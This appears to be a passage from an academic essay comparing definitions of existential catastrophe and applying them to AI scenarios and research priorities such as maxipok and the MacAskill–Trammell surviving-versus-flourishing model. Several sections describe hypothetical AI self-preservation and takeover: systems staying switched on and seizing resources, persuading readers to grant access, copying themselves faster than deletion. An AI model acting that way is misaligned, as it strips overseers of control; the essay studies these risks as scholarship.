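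They note that our ancestors tens of thousands of years ago had brains much like ours but could not cure infections or cross an ocean in a day. Most of the difference in what we can do comes from technology and institutions. An AI system should therefore be compared with people using their tools, including other AI systems, which is a much higher standard than an unaided expert.

A system's power also depends on what people let it use. A mediocre system that controls a national electricity grid could do more immediate damage than a more capable one that can prove any provable theorem but can only print its proofs. A catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend limiting AI systems' permissions, monitoring what the systems do and keeping ways to stop them.

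One reply is that a system can use its ability to acquire power. In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed strategy, social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity among the skills that a superintelligence could use to gain influence. Even a machine that can only print text might persuade a reader to give it more access. The distinction between ability and power does not settle whether permissions would hold against a much more capable system, which is a question about security.

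People may also hand over power without being manipulated. If an AI system manages a company better than its directors do, competitors that refuse to use one may lose money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such changes to take decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly and regulators can intervene. Much of their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is therefore about how quickly institutions will delegate decisions to AI, and whether those institutions could take back control.

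Comparing AI with people who use AI has a weakness too. For some years, strong chess players working with computers could beat computers playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human partner contributed less. If the same happened in another field, people with AI would be as capable as the AI because the AI would be doing the work. The comparison would then be a poor measure of whether people were still in charge.

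Chess may be a poor guide to other fields, however. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have little room to outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the result is unpredictable. Chance limits performance there, as perfect play does in noughts and crosses. If many important tasks are like that, a machine could be as intelligent as physics allows and still not "greatly exceed" humans in virtually all domains. It might nevertheless gain enormous power from the few domains where much better performance is possible, such as writing software, yet the definition would not count it as superintelligent.

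## Applying the definitions to AI scenarios

Many of the outcomes that people fear from AI are existential catastrophes under some definitions but not others. The table applies three of these definitions to five scenarios. "Premature extinction" follows Greaves and means the early end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Best possible future lost" is the literal reading of lost potential, leaving aside freak events such as quantum fluctuations. The last column uses Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence.

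| Scenario | Premature extinction? | Best possible future lost? | Most expected value lost? | Needs superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually assumed, but narrower systems might be enough |
| People survive but gradually lose their influence to AI | No | Only if they can never regain it | Yes, if recovery is unlikely and life without influence is poor | Not at the start |
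| AI makes a dictatorship permanent | No | Yes, unless some chance of escape or reform remains | Yes | No |
| AI systems replace humanity | Depends on whether they are sentient | Depends on the best future they could create | Depends on the lives they have or create | No |
| People lose control of AI and later regain it | No | No | Yes, if recovery looked unlikely at the time | No |

As before, the numerical examples start from a future with an expected value of 80 and give extinction a value of 0.

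### Takeover and dictatorship

A takeover that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe under all three definitions, as long as the machines have no feelings and never create anyone who does. Most accounts of such a takeover begin with a superintelligence. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces these accounts to two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies could be used as raw material.

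*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that this conclusion depends on a much stronger claim than the usual thesis that many systems would find power useful. The stronger claim is that many would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The paper examines one informal and one formal argument for this claim and finds serious obstacles to both. If the paper is right, this kind of takeover is less likely than people have thought, but it would still be an existential catastrophe.

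An AI system might cause extinction without outclassing people in virtually all domains. Kasirzadeh notes that some writers also worry about systems with extreme but narrow abilities. Such a system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it would meet the draft treaty's definition if it could destroy humanity.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI could make a dictatorship unusually hard to overthrow. Even totalitarian states have needed people to serve in their police and armies. Those people can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup, and a ruler who mistreats the population they come from risks losing their loyalty. Automated surveillance could detect a revolt before it spread, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives.

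A regime could do this with AI that falls short of superintelligence, as long as the AI is good at surveillance, policing and administration and reliably obeys the regime. Lasting as long as humanity does is harder, because the regime must also survive succession disputes, rival states and its own mistakes. More capable AI might help with these, but it would also be harder to control.

The best possible future is still achievable as long as any way out remains, as in Greaves's case of the narrow escape hatch. Even if nobody could overthrow the regime, a later dictator might decide to govern well and would still have the resources to build a good future. Under the literal reading of potential, that possibility, however unlikely, is enough to keep the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe.

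### Replacement by AI systems

Greaves holds that what matters most fundamentally is that large numbers of beings with good lives exist throughout the long future. AI successors could be such beings, or they could be unfeeling machines that create them. If only unfeeling machines survived, that would count as extinction under Greaves's definition but not under Bostrom's, because only hers requires sentient survivors for extinction to be avoided.

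| The AI successors | Extinction in Greaves's sense? | Extinction in Bostrom's sense? | Most expected value lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are sentient and have good lives | No | No | No |
| Are sentient and have miserable lives | No | No | Yes |
| Are not sentient but create many beings with good lives | Yes, at least until intelligent beings with feelings exist again | No | No |
| Are not sentient and create nobody who is | Yes | No | Yes |

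The scenario with miserable successors shows the weakness of both extinction definitions. A galaxy full of suffering machines could be far worse than an empty one, but it isn't extinction under either definition because intelligent, sentient life has survived. Bostrom would have to classify that future as a flawed realisation instead.

There is no agreed test for machine sentience, so people may have to judge a replacement without knowing which row of the table applies. Suppose the successors have a 30% chance of being sentient, and that their future is worth 80 if they are and 0 if they are not. The expected value after the replacement is 24, a loss of 70%. That is an existential catastrophe at a 50% threshold but not at a 90% threshold. Better evidence about machine consciousness could raise or lower the expected loss enough to change the classification.

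Under a definition of existential catastrophe based on total value, how machines replace humanity hardly affects whether the event qualifies. If machines killed eight billion people and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, the value lost in the deaths would be a tiny part of the total, and most expected value would remain. Many readers will find it appalling that such a massacre might not count. It would still be one of the worst crimes ever committed, and anyone who wants to prevent it has to state that goal separately.

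Replacement does not require superintelligence either. If humanity died out from another cause, such as a pandemic, AI systems that could maintain their own hardware and power supply might keep running.

### A loss of control that people reverse

Suppose an AI system takes over the world's computer networks and people have a 5% chance of regaining control. The future is worth 100 if they succeed and 1 if they fail. The takeover reduces the future's expected value from 80 to 5.95, a loss of about 93%, which is an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold. If people then regain control, the expected value rises from 5.95 to 100, which is an existential eucatastrophe.

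If the chance of recovery had been 60%, the expected value would have fallen only to 60.4, a loss of about a quarter, and the episode would not have been an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The two episodes could look identical in a history book, so survivors of the first might not realize they had been lucky and might conclude that the danger had never been existential.

People could lose control of a system well short of superintelligence, such as one that copied itself to new computers faster than they could delete it. They would probably have a better chance of recovering than they would against a superintelligence, which could anticipate more of their countermeasures.

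### Decisive and accumulative risk

These scenarios are easiest to classify when they have an obvious turning point. Kasirzadeh objects that researchers have concentrated on such cases. She calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or irreversible decline. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI-related disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to cope, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

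She illustrates it with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then each problem is serious, but none threatens humanity on its own:

- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
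- Democracies as well as dictatorships monitor their citizens, who censor themselves and no longer trust institutions.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.
- AI profiling has made discrimination routine, with little chance of appeal.

In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications begin to fail under the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

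MISTER involves no superintelligence. Many ordinary systems each damage a few sectors, and damage in one sector makes the others more fragile. In the decisive hypothesis, by contrast, one system reaches into every part of society and grows more powerful as it does so.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that survivors could never rebuild, even over thousands of years. If they probably could, MISTER would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe under any of the three definitions.

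### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no final shock. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Wages make up around 60% of US national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Ideologies need people to spread them, so even harmful ones have had to leave enough followers alive to do so.

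If AI systems do most of the work, these dependencies weaken. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care about its citizens, much like governments funded mainly by oil today. People can still vote, but officials rely on AI to draft the laws and explain what they mean.

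Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another part worse. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This can happen even if no AI system plots against anyone and each does exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford what they need to survive.

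Disempowerment is harder to classify if people remain prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. If a powerless, prosperous future is worth 30, the loss from 80 is about 63%, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one. If AI systems govern so well that the future is worth 70, the loss meets neither. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* reports that the philosopher Adam Bales separates three notions of disempowerment and argues that disempowerment, in many senses of the word, could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Readers therefore can't treat a probability of disempowerment as a probability of existential catastrophe unless the forecaster also says how bad the resulting life would be.

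The process can begin without superintelligence, because AI only has to be a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another. But by the end, machines would outperform people in almost every role in society. Together they might well qualify as one of Bostrom's collective superintelligences, even though nobody could identify the date when they became one.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat the public as onlookers. In his view, they describe feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and to screenwriters who bargained and went on strike over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, which makes a uniform global slide less likely. He uses "social singularity"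 for the point where people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development.

Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to think an unopposed decline less likely, but a weaker reason to expect opposition to succeed. The direct impact of the Luddites' revolt was short-lived, even though their opponents still depended on human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why countries that held out might fall behind. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. In that case, resistance would turn a gradual loss of influence into one that could be dated to the failed uprising.

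### When a slow catastrophe happens

Most of the definitions do not mention speed, so they can include slow losses. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's 2002 paper, which describes the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values and says that this matters now because near-term choices may decide whether it becomes inevitable. Kasirzadeh also uses a standard definition, extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and argues that the MISTER scenario satisfies it. She disputes other people's assumptions about causes, not the definition.

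Her best evidence that the definitions themselves are at fault is a passage in Ord's *The Precipice*, where he says he means "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Read literally, this excludes harms that merely add up. But Ord also dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, which can come in the middle of a slow process. So he seems to require that humanity's future be lost at a particular moment, but not that anything dramatic happen then.

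"Event" can also cover a long period. Greaves's possible examples of existential eucatastrophes include the Industrial Revolution, which took decades. If it counts as an event, so can an equally slow change for the worse.

The threshold can still give odd results when people apply it to one stage at a time. Suppose that in MISTER the years of erosion reduce expected value from 80 to 10, a loss of 87.5%, and the cyberattack then reduces it from 10 to 0.5, a loss of 95%. At a 90% threshold, only the attack counts as an existential catastrophe, although the erosion removed more than seven times as much value. Treating the erosion and the attack as one event avoids this mistake, because the combined loss is over 99%.

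Gradual disempowerment involves no attack that would attract attention. One of the definitions that Greaves considers can still cover it, because it compares the expected value of the future at two dates, using objective chances, and does not require a specific event in between. Suppose that value falls by 30% in each of seven decades. The total loss is about 92%, so an existential catastrophe has occurred over the 70 years if the threshold is a 90% loss. Yet no single decade contains one, even if the threshold is a 50% loss. A government that reviewed each decade separately could therefore miss the catastrophe.

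Expected value can also collapse rather than decline steadily, even while daily life is still pleasant, because it depends on what is likely to happen later. If a country's last realistic chance to limit its dependence on AI passes in the second decade, most of the loss in expected value occurs then, although its effects appear over the following decades. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and the arrangement becomes irreversible.

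A forecast can change depending on whether a catastrophe is dated from the loss of expected value or from extinction. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, but expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. On his account, the loss of expected value could come up to 20 years before extinction.

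### How anyone would know

A society losing its influence might look successful, with a growing economy, falling crime and improving public services. Even wages may be a poor warning sign, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking specific measures, including AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much these systems spend without supervision. The complexity of new laws could indicate whether citizens can still understand them. Such figures would show how much influence people have now, but not whether they could regain any they had lost.

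*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes low influence from permanent disempowerment. It represents people's effective influence as a number between 0, for none, and 1, for strong influence. People are permanently disempowered only if their score is low and they have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. For example, if two countries both scored 0.1 but only the first country's parliament could still take decisions back from AI, only the second country would have lost its influence permanently. The paper adds that choosing which kinds of influence to count is partly a value judgement.

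A more direct test would be to take a function back from AI periodically, as hospitals test their emergency generators. Officials could run a tax office or a court without AI for a month and record what went wrong. If each trial cost more than the last, or if politicians became too afraid to hold them, the chance of recovery would probably be falling. Even a complete failure would not prove that the loss was permanent, because people might relearn the skills later, so any judgment made at the time would have to be a probability.

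## Using the definitions to set research priorities

A different definition would often lead a research director to divide a budget differently, because a project that falls just outside the definition may get nothing under a rule such as maxipok.

### A procedure

Five steps help to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of a forecast.

1. Fix the definition and the baseline. Write down what counts as an existential catastrophe, which outcome has a value of zero, and what would happen if the money did nothing.
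2. List the outcomes, including those close to the boundary, and give each a probability and a value.
3. Estimate what the research would change, meaning how much probability it would move and from which outcome to which.
4. Weigh scale (how much value is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring).
5. Repeat the exercise under a rival definition. If the ranking changes while the probabilities and values stay the same, the definition is responsible.

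Suppose a director holds the following beliefs, where the best feasible future is worth 100. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no intelligent life follows | 5% | 0 |
| AI takes over and creates nothing of value | 15% | 0 |
| A dictatorship lasts as long as humanity does | 40% | 1 |
| Life is pleasant but falls far short of what was possible | 36% | 10 |
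| The future is close to the best feasible | 4% | 100 |

The expected value is 8. Three projects each move one percentage point of probability. Research on controlling AI moves the point from AI takeover to the three outcomes listed below it, in proportion to their probabilities, which adds 0.1 to the expected value. Work on preventing coups moves it from the dictatorship to the pleasant future, which adds 0.09. Work on better values and institutions moves it from the pleasant future to the near-best one, which adds 0.9.

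Those three figures don't depend on the definition of existential catastrophe. The definition matters when the director uses it to choose which projects to consider. If a catastrophe has to leave almost no value, only the research on controlling AI reduces existential risk. If it has to destroy more than 90% of the value of the best feasible future, preventing coups counts too. If destroying exactly 90% is enough, the pleasant future is also a catastrophe. Preventing coups then no longer counts, because it only replaces one catastrophe with another, but work on values and institutions does, along with the research on controlling AI. A director who follows maxipok would therefore consider different projects under different definitions, even with the same beliefs about the world. The first two definitions would exclude the most valuable project, the work on values and institutions.

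The third project is worth nine times as much as the first per percentage point moved, so it could be up to nine times harder and still be the better choice.

### Agendas built on the terms

In 2013, Beckstead argued for pursuing positive trajectory changes of every kind. One reader replied online that machine superintelligence was a uniquely foreseeable source of lasting change. The reader argued that if somebody is almost certain to build it, nearly all our influence on the far future must come from influencing how it is developed. The reader found it implausible that the ripple effects of malaria donations would help with this more than direct research would.

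The argument depends on a demanding definition of superintelligence. A system that matches people across a broad range of tasks would satisfy the first part of Sanders and Casar's definition, but might have no lasting effect on the world's values. The reader first wrote about a superintelligent "singleton", a single decision-maker in charge of the world, and removed the word when someone asked why there would be only one. The reader thought the argument worked without it, but if many systems shared power, the future would also depend on laws, markets and elections, which people can influence without doing AI research.

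The Global Priorities Institute, which was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, set out a broader agenda in *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*. It divided the subject into catastrophic risk from AI, the trajectory of civilisation, and digital minds (AI systems that might deserve moral consideration). The catastrophes it listed were extinction, disempowerment and AI-enabled dictatorship. The trajectory category included lasting benefits as well as harms such as a world locked into high inequality, low privacy and little freedom.

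The boundary between the first two topics is a matter of degree, because a sufficiently unequal and unfree world is hard to distinguish from a dictatorship. This matters little in an agenda that covers both, but it would matter if a funder supported only the first. The Global Priorities Institute also left open whether researchers should concentrate on reducing the risk of extinction or on improving our prospects if we survive, and it said that people need not be longtermists to care about either.

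Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive deserves roughly as much priority as survival. MacAskill suggests working to prevent concentrations of power, to give advanced AI good and reflective values, and to improve decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, rather than committing to a particular utopia now.

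### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell put numbers on this argument in a 2025 paper, which MacAskill later reposted on the EA Forum (MacAskill 2026, *Supplement*). They measure the value that Earth-originating intelligent life adds to the universe on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100%. The best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile of the futures a person thinks possible, so a few could score above 100%.

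Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity never suffers one. The expected value of the future is approximately S × F. The full formula also includes the chance of surviving after this century, but MacAskill and Trammell assume that none of the actions they compare would change it, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

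In an example used to illustrate the model, the chance of surviving this century (S) is 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 10% of the best feasible future, which gives an expected value of 8%. Ending all existential risk this century would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the surviving future would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, 36 times as much. As MacAskill points out, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending the risk entirely.

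The ratio depends on how one measures progress. Increasing F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as increasing S by the same amount. The ratio of 36 comes from comparing equal shares of each problem, such as solving 1% of each. MacAskill and Trammell prefer that comparison, and its result varies widely with the starting estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Scale of the flourishing problem relative to survival |
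|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | About 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

The two problems have the same scale when S, the chance that humanity survives, equals F, the expected value of a surviving future as a share of the best feasible one. Survival has the greater scale only if S is lower than F. Someone who puts S at 30% and F at 60% should therefore see survival as the larger problem.

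MacAskill and Trammell add that a world in which someone has to prevent a catastrophe may be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The badly run world then accounts for 95% of preventable catastrophes, so the expected value of a rescued future is 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% simple average of the two worlds.

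The correlation could also run the other way. If AI needs less computing power than people think, a dangerous system could arrive sooner, but the same efficiency would let a good civilisation create more value with its resources. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing, though they call the matter debatable. Still, the example gives funders a reason to ask what kind of world their project would save.

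### What counts as surviving

The 36-fold difference depends on the model's boundary for survival. MacAskill and Trammell count an outcome as a failure to survive if it essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. They allow this margin because even a future under misaligned AI is unlikely to be worth exactly zero. If the boundary were exactly zero, preventing an AI takeover would arguably count as work on flourishing.

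This boundary is far lower than the thresholds in most definitions of existential catastrophe. Suppose an event eliminates the chance of extinction but locks in a future worth exactly 10% of the best feasible one. S rises from 80% to 100%, F stays at 10%, and the expected value rises from 8% to 10%. In the model, humanity survives and the event is an improvement. But humanity also loses 90% of the value of the best feasible future, so someone who reads "potential" as the best future still possible could call the event an existential catastrophe.

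A researcher who accepts the first description might help bring the event about, while one who accepts the second would try to stop it. Comparing expected values resolves this disagreement only if the estimate of 8% already includes everything people could do later to improve the future. If later reforms would have raised F above 12.5%, keeping the future open would have been worth more than the lock-in.

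The director's beliefs from the start of this section show how much the choice of definition can change the comparison. The expected value is 8 in every row below. "Ending catastrophes" means replacing them with the average future that avoids them.

| What counts as an existential catastrophe | Chance of avoiding one | Average value if avoided | Gain from ending catastrophes | Gain from perfecting the rest |
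|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end of all intelligent life, with AI as a possible survivor | 95% | 8.4 | 0.4 | 87 |
| Almost no value left, as in the model | 80% | 10 | 2 | 72 |
| More than 90% of the best feasible future lost | 40% | 19 | 11 | 32 |
| At least 90% of the best feasible future lost | 4% | 100 | 92 | 0 |

In the first row, perfecting the surviving future looks about 200 times as important as ending catastrophes, and in the last row it looks worthless, although the director's forecasts are the same in both. The claim that flourishing has 36 times the scale of survival therefore depends partly on drawing the boundary of catastrophe close to zero.

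MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their boundary between surviving and flourishing can be unintuitive, since some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others count as low flourishing. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also come under flourishing, because their value is far below zero rather than close to it. A funder who read only the labels might not realize that work on flourishing includes preventing such futures.

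### The Existential Choices debate

The same difficulty arose when Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited EA Forum users to spend a week debating whether it is better to put the next bit of money or effort into reducing "the chance of our extinction" or into increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Users could mark their positions on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. "Our" meant Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include digital minds.

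Participants in that week's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* gave very different probabilities. A user called finm put literal extinction this century at much less than 1%, partly because the survival of AI would not count as extinction. MacAskill suggested 1–5% for reaching a point of no return, after which most mammals are dead and no technological species ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, gave roughly 90% for misaligned superintelligence wiping out the biosphere without one. He doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

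This disagreement is partly about facts, since Colbourn expects a disaster that the others think unlikely, and partly about who counts as a survivor. Tremlett said during the symposium that the definition should probably have mentioned sentience, because he had not meant a world of unfeeling machines to count as survival. Both kinds of disagreement have a large effect on priorities. If a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, ending a 1% risk adds 0.1% of the best future's value, while ending a 90% risk adds 9%, as much as perfecting the future in the 10% of cases that would have survived anyway.

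One contributor to the *Discussion Thread* thought that work on existential risk from AI was almost entirely about improving futures where "we" survive, even if all the humans die. Someone who expects the machines to have no feelings would classify the same work as preventing extinction. Another forum user, jackva, called the debate strange and possibly counterproductive, because few projects differ predictably in which of these two goals they serve. jackva also worried that publicly trading extinction off against other losses would alienate potential allies.

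That criticism is fair for much AI research, which might prevent both extinction and a bad future. It is weaker for work that mostly affects one or the other, such as stockpiling protective equipment to help people survive pandemics, or deciding who may own distant star systems if humanity survives.

### Neglectedness and tractability

A large problem may still not be worth funding if others are already working on it or nobody can make progress. MacAskill and Trammell expect work on flourishing to be 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival. People don't want to die, so they will probably spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but there is no comparable demand for using distant galaxies well. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that killed them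 all.

Participants in the symposium doubted the trillion-dollar figure. Officials use the value of a statistical life to compare ordinary safety measures, and the amount governments spend to save a life differs greatly between aviation and disease prevention, so the figure is poor evidence of what anyone would pay to prevent extinction. But the broader point does not depend on it, since fear of death clearly motivates more people than concern about distant galaxies.

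Neglectedness also varies within a subject. Many people work against autocracy, but MacAskill and Trammell say very few study how to prevent military coups carried out with AI. A funder who judged neglectedness by work on autocracy as a whole could miss that gap.

Their main reservation is tractability, which they estimate is 10 to 100 times lower for work on flourishing. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research or better ventilation. Rules on AI rights or space usually require many governments to agree, and some people may resist them out of self-interest. Many of the decisions are also further off, and by then AI systems could do much of the research and today's work may be irrelevant. A new field takes years to build, so this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

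David Manheim's essay *…but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, listed on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) page, expresses doubt that increasing the value of futures is tractable. But a contributor to another copy of the *Discussion Thread* suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction, and suggested designing political processes for digital minds.

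MacAskill and Trammell are most encouraged by the history of AI safety. About a decade ago, they were sceptical that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and there were almost no organisations to join or fund. Early research and new institutions changed that. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems, such as choosing values for today's AI systems or settling who owns the minerals on an asteroid. The history of AI safety shows that a field can grow, but it is less clear that this growth has reduced the risk.

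MacAskill and Trammell also argue that tractability rarely varies as much as scale. Suppose that each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve 1%, so solving 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve all of it. Few large and neglected problems can be that easy, and they think that most problems on which any progress seems possible fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

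Their best guess is that scale favours flourishing by about 100 times. Multiplying all three estimates gives flourishing an advantage of between 10 and 1,000 times. However, they claim only that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable, and MacAskill says that doubts about tractability stop him from confidently ranking flourishing first. Work on flourishing would have to be between 1,000 and 10,000 times less tractable to cancel the advantage completely. That is possible if most improvements fade or would have happened anyway, which Ord's formulas show can remove nearly all of their value.

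### For and against maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turned the same thinking into a direct argument against maxipok. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 stands for the baseline, in which the money or time goes to waste, and the subscript 1 stands for the action. The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Maxipok is a good guide when the second term is small.

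In the main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would eliminate this 1% risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make every later period 5% less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government because it lowers existential risk, even though it makes the future worse by 4 points overall. The government would make the future better overall only if the bioweapon risk were above 5%.

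Bostrom's reply to Beckstead suggests a defence of maxipok. Choices like this are rare if likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. One participant in the 2013 discussion similarly compared building safe superintelligence to a pass-fail test. If Dichotomy is true, almost all anyone can usefully do is shift probability from the nearly worthless futures to the very good ones.

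MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing it. The first is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually work out what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

Value might also have a low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. But suffering does not seem to have a matching limit, so bad futures could vary enormously, and making one of them less bad could be the best thing to do. Even a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, so a low limit on value would not support maxipok.

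The remaining possibility is that the best use of resources is over a thousand times better than nearly all the likely alternatives. A future devoted to one of those alternatives would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that different groups could divide up space, and if a third of it went to the best use, the future would have about a third of the greatest possible value. Slightly increasing that share would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

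That last argument is strongest if there are only a few large groups. A commenter on the forum summary, *Against Maxipok*, observed that if thousands of groups divided up space, their good and bad choices might average out. Most surviving futures would then have similar value and no one could do much to change the average, so the priority would again be surviving until space was divided.

Another commenter objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so one failure does not refute it. A better test would compare how often maxipok and rival rules lead to good choices, but nobody has produced that comparison. The world-government case shows only that maxipok can go wrong. The commenter also wanted practical guidance for finding better options, which is harder to provide than a counterexample.

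The same commenter suggested a weaker version of Dichotomy: perhaps most lock-ins that move us away from the best outcomes would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been without them. If so, those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be part of maxipok. People would then disagree much less about what to fund, although they would still disagree about how many moderately bad lock-ins there are.

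Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. A further comment on *Against Maxipok* pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This is a serious practical advantage, but less so over proposals to delay lock-in, such as the temporary ban on claiming space resources that MacAskill and Assadi suggest, or treaties that lapse unless governments renew them. States can accept these without agreeing on an ideal future.

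All of this assumes that changes other than extinction can last. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, argued in the symposium that extinction is permanent but improvements to values and institutions may fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill thought a lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said much depended on what "lock-in" meant.

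MacAskill and Assadi expect AGI to make lock-in possible. A system that enforces a constitution could store exact copies of itself and check its present goals against them. Settled star systems might also be easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division of space could last. Earlier events can matter by leading to lock-in later. For example, a dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AGI before those years run out. However, a forum commenter suggested that an AI that kept learning might gradually change what its concepts meant, and therefore its values.

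MacAskill and Assadi say that even if Mogensen's worry is correct and only extinction has lasting effects, this would support maximising the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, rather than maxipok. AI systems that replaced us could carry that civilisation on, so work on AI alignment, which Ord ranks among the highest priorities, would then lose its main justification.

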